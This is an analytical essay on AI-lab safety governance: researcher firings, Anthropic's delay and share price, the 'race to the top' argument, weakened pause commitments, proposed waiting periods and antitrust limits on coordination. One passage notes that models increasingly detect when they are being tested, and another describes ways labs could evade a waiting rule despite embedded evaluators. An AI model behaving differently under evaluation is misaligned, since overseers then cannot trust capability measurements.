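OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at about the same time. The company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Eight days later, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. In the full statement, which Financial Express reproduces, the leaders deny that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and say they had championed the three researchers' work.

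Korbak gives a different account. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

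Companies often keep the reasons for a dismissal private, and an employee who works with outside auditors can still share something he shouldn't. OpenAI may be right. Either way, if staff don't know which conversation with METR got Korbak fired, the cautious ones will talk to METR less. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an outside evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

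Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to reduce its cooperation with METR. The company announced its embedded assessors the following month, so it did not abandon outside review, although critics think the assessors have too little access.

### Do departures change anything?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that leaving can weaken the complaints because those who care most are often the first to go. If the head of alignment in the invented case resigns over snapshot A, the lab still releases it on the 14th. Her successor will have seen what happened and may ask for three days next time, or none.

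A safety researcher's resignation also interrupts less commercial work than an engineer's. The next model may be late if the person who runs pretraining leaves, but the launch goes ahead without someone who studies hidden goals, and the lab can give his chips to another team. Safety staff who resign therefore have to rely on publicity, which worked for Coxon but may work less well as more people do it. Robinson himself wrote that such announcements had become "something of a cliché".

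Departures have more effect when researchers join a rival, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. A lab that wants to keep prominent researchers like him has to give them chips and some influence. Labs have less incentive to do this if all the leading labs disappoint these researchers and they leave the industry.

The record since 2024 supports both views. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's leaders left, which fits the idea that departures mostly remove dissenters. In September 2026, executives promised outside evaluators after many staff at several companies objected within a few months of a serious incident, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. Nobody can separate the effect of the resignations from that of the incident, but a large group objecting at once is harder to replace than one person.

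### Anthropic's share price

Investors may also reward caution. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the essay that explained the delay to Anthropic's next model. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, or about 5% by MarketBeat's prices, from $91.88 to $96.62. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45.

The rise in Anthropic's share price may not show that investors approved of the delay, because other events that day could also have raised it. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy an index must then buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the company. AI shares were already recovering, as finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) reports, and the Nasdaq Composite was up 1.2% around midday.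 *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations and reports of a coming announcement about encryption.

The delay wasn't entirely news either. Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it would start pretraining more than a month late, and investors had been able to trade on that since the first day. The essay added some details and disclosed the transfer of staff, so the price rise measures at most how investors judged that new information.

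The shares were also moving a lot for other reasons. They rose 24% between their low on 25 November and their close two days later, before Amodei published anything. The following Thursday they closed 8.3% higher, the day Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join another index, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). A rise of 5% or 7% at the open is not unusual for a share this volatile. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that investors are still working out how to value the company.

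Even if the delay did raise the price, investors may have liked it for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. They may have expected lower spending on rented chips, or better treatment from regulators, which *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) mentions as one interpretation while warning that outsiders can't tell what moved the price. A fairer test would collect a dozen similar announcements from several companies and subtract the movement of comparable shares on each day. Only one leading lab with no other large business had listed its shares by then, so this test could not yet be run. The price does show that a company can announce a six-week delay without frightening shareholders, which may reassure other executives considering one.

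### Does safety talk protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that labs call for caution because it helps them sell their models. Open models, many of them Chinese, are cheaper and not far behind the best closed ones. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of calls to slow down "very suspicious", Tom's Hardware reports. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let the leading companies form a "safety cartel".

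But both critics also think the companies' fears are sincere. Loke says the companies have some safety concerns and some commercial anxiety, and von Thun says many of these views are "very genuinely held". The two motives are compatible, because a company can profit from warning about a real risk. People can remove the refusals from an open model whether or not Anthropic gains from pointing it out.

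Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and that this had real commercial consequences. This is his own account, and nobody knows how well that version would have sold. But the delay is some evidence of his sincerity, because Anthropic had no product on the market and so no market share to defend.

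Zuckerberg has commercial interests too, so if profiting from an opinion makes it suspect, his opinion that nobody needs to slow down is also suspect. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta is releasing open models again, and he argues that slowing American releases by even a month could help foreign rivals. He described the Muse delay as the right thing "for people and for us".

It is more useful to ask whom a proposal would hurt. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would hurt its rivals and do OpenAI very little harm. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. That would hurt Anthropic considerably, because it relies on Claude for so much of its research, and foreign rivals not bound by the rule could use the time to catch up.

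Audits are a harder case because their cost doesn't rise in proportion to a company's revenue. A $10 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million in revenue 10%. Anthropic could sincerely support compulsory audits and still gain from the burden they place on smaller competitors. Lawmakers can limit that advantage by exempting small developers, as California does by applying the strictest parts of SB 53 only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

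## The argument for a safety-focused lab at the frontier

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet the company builds some of the most advanced AI there is. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less. Dario Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". It rests on four premises:

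1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Useful alignment research needs access to the most capable models.
3. A leading lab can set standards that its rivals copy.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel these gains.

The claim that somebody else will build powerful AI is easier to believe now than in 2021, when seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would keep developing AI if Anthropic closed. Anthropic's success may have attracted some of their funding, though nobody can say how much.

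The case for working on frontier models is partly right. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers can't study them on weaker ones. In September 2026, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax on open models, and Anthropic's automated researchers did most of their repairs on open models with seven billion parameters or fewer. The automated researchers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, so the work did need a strong model, though not necessarily the world's best. A safety lab that stayed slightly behind could do much of the same research a few months later.

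Amodei uses recruiting as an example of how standards spread. Many people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of what recruits want.

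Amodei accepts that the strategy has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the race to the top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. However, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin quotes Anthropic as saying "you can't do safety from second place", in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The difference matters because a company that can do its safety work from second place has much less reason to hurry.

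### When a careful lab lowers the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Four labs are racing to build powerful AI. The careful one has a 50% chance of getting there first, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 10%. If one of the other three gets there first, the chance of disaster is 20%. The total risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. Without the careful lab, it would be 20%. If the rivals also copy some of the careful lab's practices and their risk falls to 16%, the total drops to 13%.

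But a strong competitor makes everyone hurry, which leaves less time for alignment research. If the hurry multiplies all these risks by 1.54, the total is back at 20% and the careful lab has not reduced it.

Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided labs used the time for alignment. If he is right, a company that brings those capabilities forward by a year does serious harm and needs to produce a large benefit elsewhere to make up for it.

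Nobody has measured how much sooner more capable AI will arrive because of Anthropic. Without the company, many of its researchers would probably have built models at OpenAI or Google, and some of its investors' money would have gone to those labs too. Anthropic's effect is therefore smaller than its size suggests, but a third or fourth strong competitor still shortens any lab's lead over the others.

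The example also shows that Anthropic's argument is compatible with a harsh remark by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In the example, the careful lab contributes 5 of the 15 points of risk, and each rival contributes about 3.3. The careful lab is the most likely single cause of a disaster because it is the most likely to finish first, but the world is still safer with it than without it, as long as it doesn't speed up the others too much.

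### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Safety frameworks are the usual example of a practice that spread between labs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025.

Anthropic deserves some of the credit for frontier labs' safety frameworks. The research group METR, then called ARC Evals, had also worked on the idea. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. California and the European Union have since passed laws that require similar documents. Anthropic probably made the first frameworks appear some months earlier and gave other labs a text to work from, but governments would most likely have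 got the later ones anyway.

Anthropic copied the good practice of publishing system cards from competitors and later published longer ones. Researchers at Google proposed the model card, a shorter document, in 2018, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic released a model card for Claude 2. This supports the idea that labs copy each other, but it also shows that a good practice can come from a lab whose safety record Anthropic's founders distrusted.

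Not every lab has adopted the practice. DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, though it may have run tests without disclosing them. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, fears that such releases strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners too, which would mean that bad practices can spread between labs the same way good ones do.

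Embedded evaluators are the best evidence for the race to the top. These evaluators are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. They check whether it follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

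OpenAI very likely copied the commitment, given the timing and the unusual standard of access. It might have given more outsiders access anyway, because METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Anthropic's pledge probably added a higher standard and a public promise. But neither company has yet given evaluators all the access it promised, and if Anthropic gives them less than employee-like access, OpenAI has little reason to offer more. Elon Musk replied to Amodei only that "Dario is right", without committing xAI to anything.

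Amodei makes a similar claim about politics. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it encouraging that other companies had "come around to the same positions" as Anthropic on regulation. But his essay also supplies another explanation for the change, because Claude Mythos Preview had just shown that frontier models could threaten banks and power grids, and rival executives could draw their own conclusions from that. Anthropic built Mythos, so it can claim some credit for alarming them, provided it also accepts some blame for the danger.

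### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

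At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the total later passed 1,000. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. They can agree because the main charge is hypocrisy, which someone can believe without thinking AI is dangerous.

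Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. The statement also does not compare Anthropic with other labs on safety. One signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index gave Anthropic a C+ in July, the highest overall grade of nine companies. Tegmark can therefore consistently think that Anthropic is the best of the nine and still not safe.

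The most serious charge is that Anthropic has hastened recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic has done so "more aggressively than any other company" by concentrating on coding. There is good evidence for this, including METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster development and the "virtuous cycle" the company described to investors, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports.

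The comparison with other companies is much less certain, because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and nobody has published an equivalent study of OpenAI or Google. A lab that measures its own acceleration and lets outsiders report the result will look worse than one that says nothing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has also advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic. That is a reason to check his organisation's claims, though most of the signatories have no such connection.

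The Center for AI Safety suspects Anthropic gets too little criticism from safety researchers. It says many of them depend on money or jobs connected with the company, whose co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This is plausible, so silence from safety groups is weak evidence that they approve.

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, he thinks they care more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. If he is right that the two companies behave alike, this is a bigger problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because a safety-focused lab that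 makes the same choices as its rivals adds a competitor to the race without giving the others a better example to copy.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both may be true, since a company can ask for a weaker bill and then support the result. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is harder to defend. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very difficult for the federal government to block a model. In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed.

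### What Anthropic says in reply

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National about the statement. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" and that it remained true to its vision.

Amodei gave a fuller defence when he answered Calvin's criticisms. He listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including very strict filtering of questions about biology, the delay to Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the disadvantages were substantial, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little choice for other reasons.

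The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles, but it is less informative about how fast the company develops models. Most of the items concern who may use Claude and for what, and a company can restrict both and still build its next model as fast as it can.

Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports remarks Amodei made to CNBC on the day the shares began trading. He compared AI's effect on the company to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said perhaps it should drive at only 90 and use the rest of the gain to build models properly. Even with that pacing, the company would move 50% faster than before. METR's estimate would put it at about 120 miles an hour on the same scale.

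An opinion column, NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, objects that Anthropic's need to keep up with rivals "can always be used to justify the speed". Amodei disagrees, saying that racing to the top means setting an example that rivals come under pressure to follow, rather than hurrying to beat less careful developers. He could answer the objection better by naming a speed that would be too fast even if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic, and a promise to pause is the closest thing to such a limit.

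### Promises to pause

A promise to pause requires no sacrifice from a company until the conditions for pausing are met. Keeping the promise may then mean losing the company's lead, so it is a harder test of its commitment to safety than publishing a system card or working with an outside evaluator.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. As Exame notes, Anthropic might have had to stop while its competitors went ahead. An October 2024 revision added a footnote allowing the company to lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

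Version 3, from February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause even if other labs did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

Other companies had already moved in this direction.

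| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release until protections are ready | 2026: no promise to pause without a significant lead |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays "critical" after protections | 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put the model on hold, or take other measures, if protections are not ready | 2025: a hold is one possible response, and following the framework may depend on what other companies do |

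OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before relaxing any requirement, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. The promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not have applied if a competitor had already released a similar model. The framework that replaced it in 2026 still lacks the measurable thresholds that the Future of Life Institute wants, so outsiders can't tell when Meta would have to stop.

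In 2024 Anthropic adopted a clause allowing it to relax protections if a rival had done so, and Google and OpenAI adopted similar clauses in 2025. The three companies may have reached the idea separately. But if Anthropic claims credit for the spread of safety frameworks, it should accept that this clause may have spread the same way.

### Would stopping alone help?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The four-lab example supports his claim, since the risk rises from 15% to 20% if the careful lab drops out and the others don't slow down.

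But the 2023 policy required Anthropic only to pause until the protections were ready, not to drop out. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months in 2026 and was still among the leaders afterwards. Kaplan's argument works well against an indefinite stop, but badly against a pause of a few months by a company that is several months ahead. Version 3 partly allows for this by excusing Anthropic from pausing only when it lacks a significant lead, though Anthropic itself decides how large its lead is.

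Critics see the revision as proof that the promise was never serious. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She adds that its policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index have accused labs of changing the standards they are supposed to meet.

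The timing partly supports the critics, because Anthropic weakened its promise just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the promise to matter. Yet in the same month it began holding back Mythos, even though no promise to pause unilaterally required it to. Anthropic mostly gave up predictability. In the two-lab game described earlier, each lab is careful only if it expects the other to be, and a rival can't plan around a decision that Anthropic makes separately for each model.

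It is also unclear whether Amodei would want a pause that everyone joined. He gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. If every country paused, only the first reason would disappear. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would then support an indefinite pause. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

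### Ways to slow down together

If the main objection is that stopping alone doesn't help, the labs need a way to slow down together. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases. OpenAI says it has discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and others, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

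Amodei's most concrete proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help improve the capabilities of its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he may lengthen the wait over time, and that he thinks models could soon be able to build their successors without people.

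Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so the progress a lab loses depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the lab loses a little over two days of progress in a 14-day wait and 15 days in a 90-day wait. If it makes research twice as fast, the lab loses 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when self-improvement is fastest. A 90-day wait also limits a lab to about four generations a year in which each model helps build the next. A 14-day wait allows about 26, so it hardly limits the lab.

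A lab could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produces a model that counts as significantly more powerful. It could also use Anthropic's exception for alignment work, because an engineer who asks the new model to fix a badly designed reward is improving the next model's behaviour and quite possibly its coding score. Embedded evaluators would catch the obvious cases if they could read the records of what staff use a model for, so a waiting period depends on access they do not fully have yet.

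Other proposals base limits on what a model can do. KTVU reports that Amodei wants a law blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed capability thresholds in November. Thresholds let a lab with good protections proceed without waiting a fixed time. Their weakness is that they depend on measuring capabilities, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

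Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved over successive pretraining runs, and has proposed using this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Labs would have to calculate it on the same text, which none of them had trained on. Even then, it wouldn't capture progress in post-training, where a growing share of capability gains now comes from, so a lab could stay within a limit on perplexity and still speed up.

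On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Better auditing might help labs trust each other enough to slow down later, but an auditor can only check a company against the limits that company has accepted.

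### The antitrust problem

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main relevant American law is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts have long been suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less or launch later. Companies that break the law can face criminal charges, and customers can sue them for three times their losses.

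A good motive may not be enough to justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that companies can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public. A lab that told a judge that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

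This suspicion has a precedent in 1969, when the American government accused the big car makers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting guilt. Labs that are legally allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could use the same meetings to delay cheaper models or keep out a smaller company.

Shared safety tests and common standards for evaluators carry much less legal risk than a joint delay, because the companies still compete on products and release dates. A company may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait, but it then has to hope that others follow. Labs that want to delay jointly could ask the Justice Department to state in advance that it has no plans to challenge their particular agreement, though a customer could still sue.

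The safest solution is a law that imposes the same waiting period on every lab, since companies can obey a law without making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt a narrow safety agreement from the Sherman Act. Either would probably need Trump's support. The Associated Press reports that he has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.
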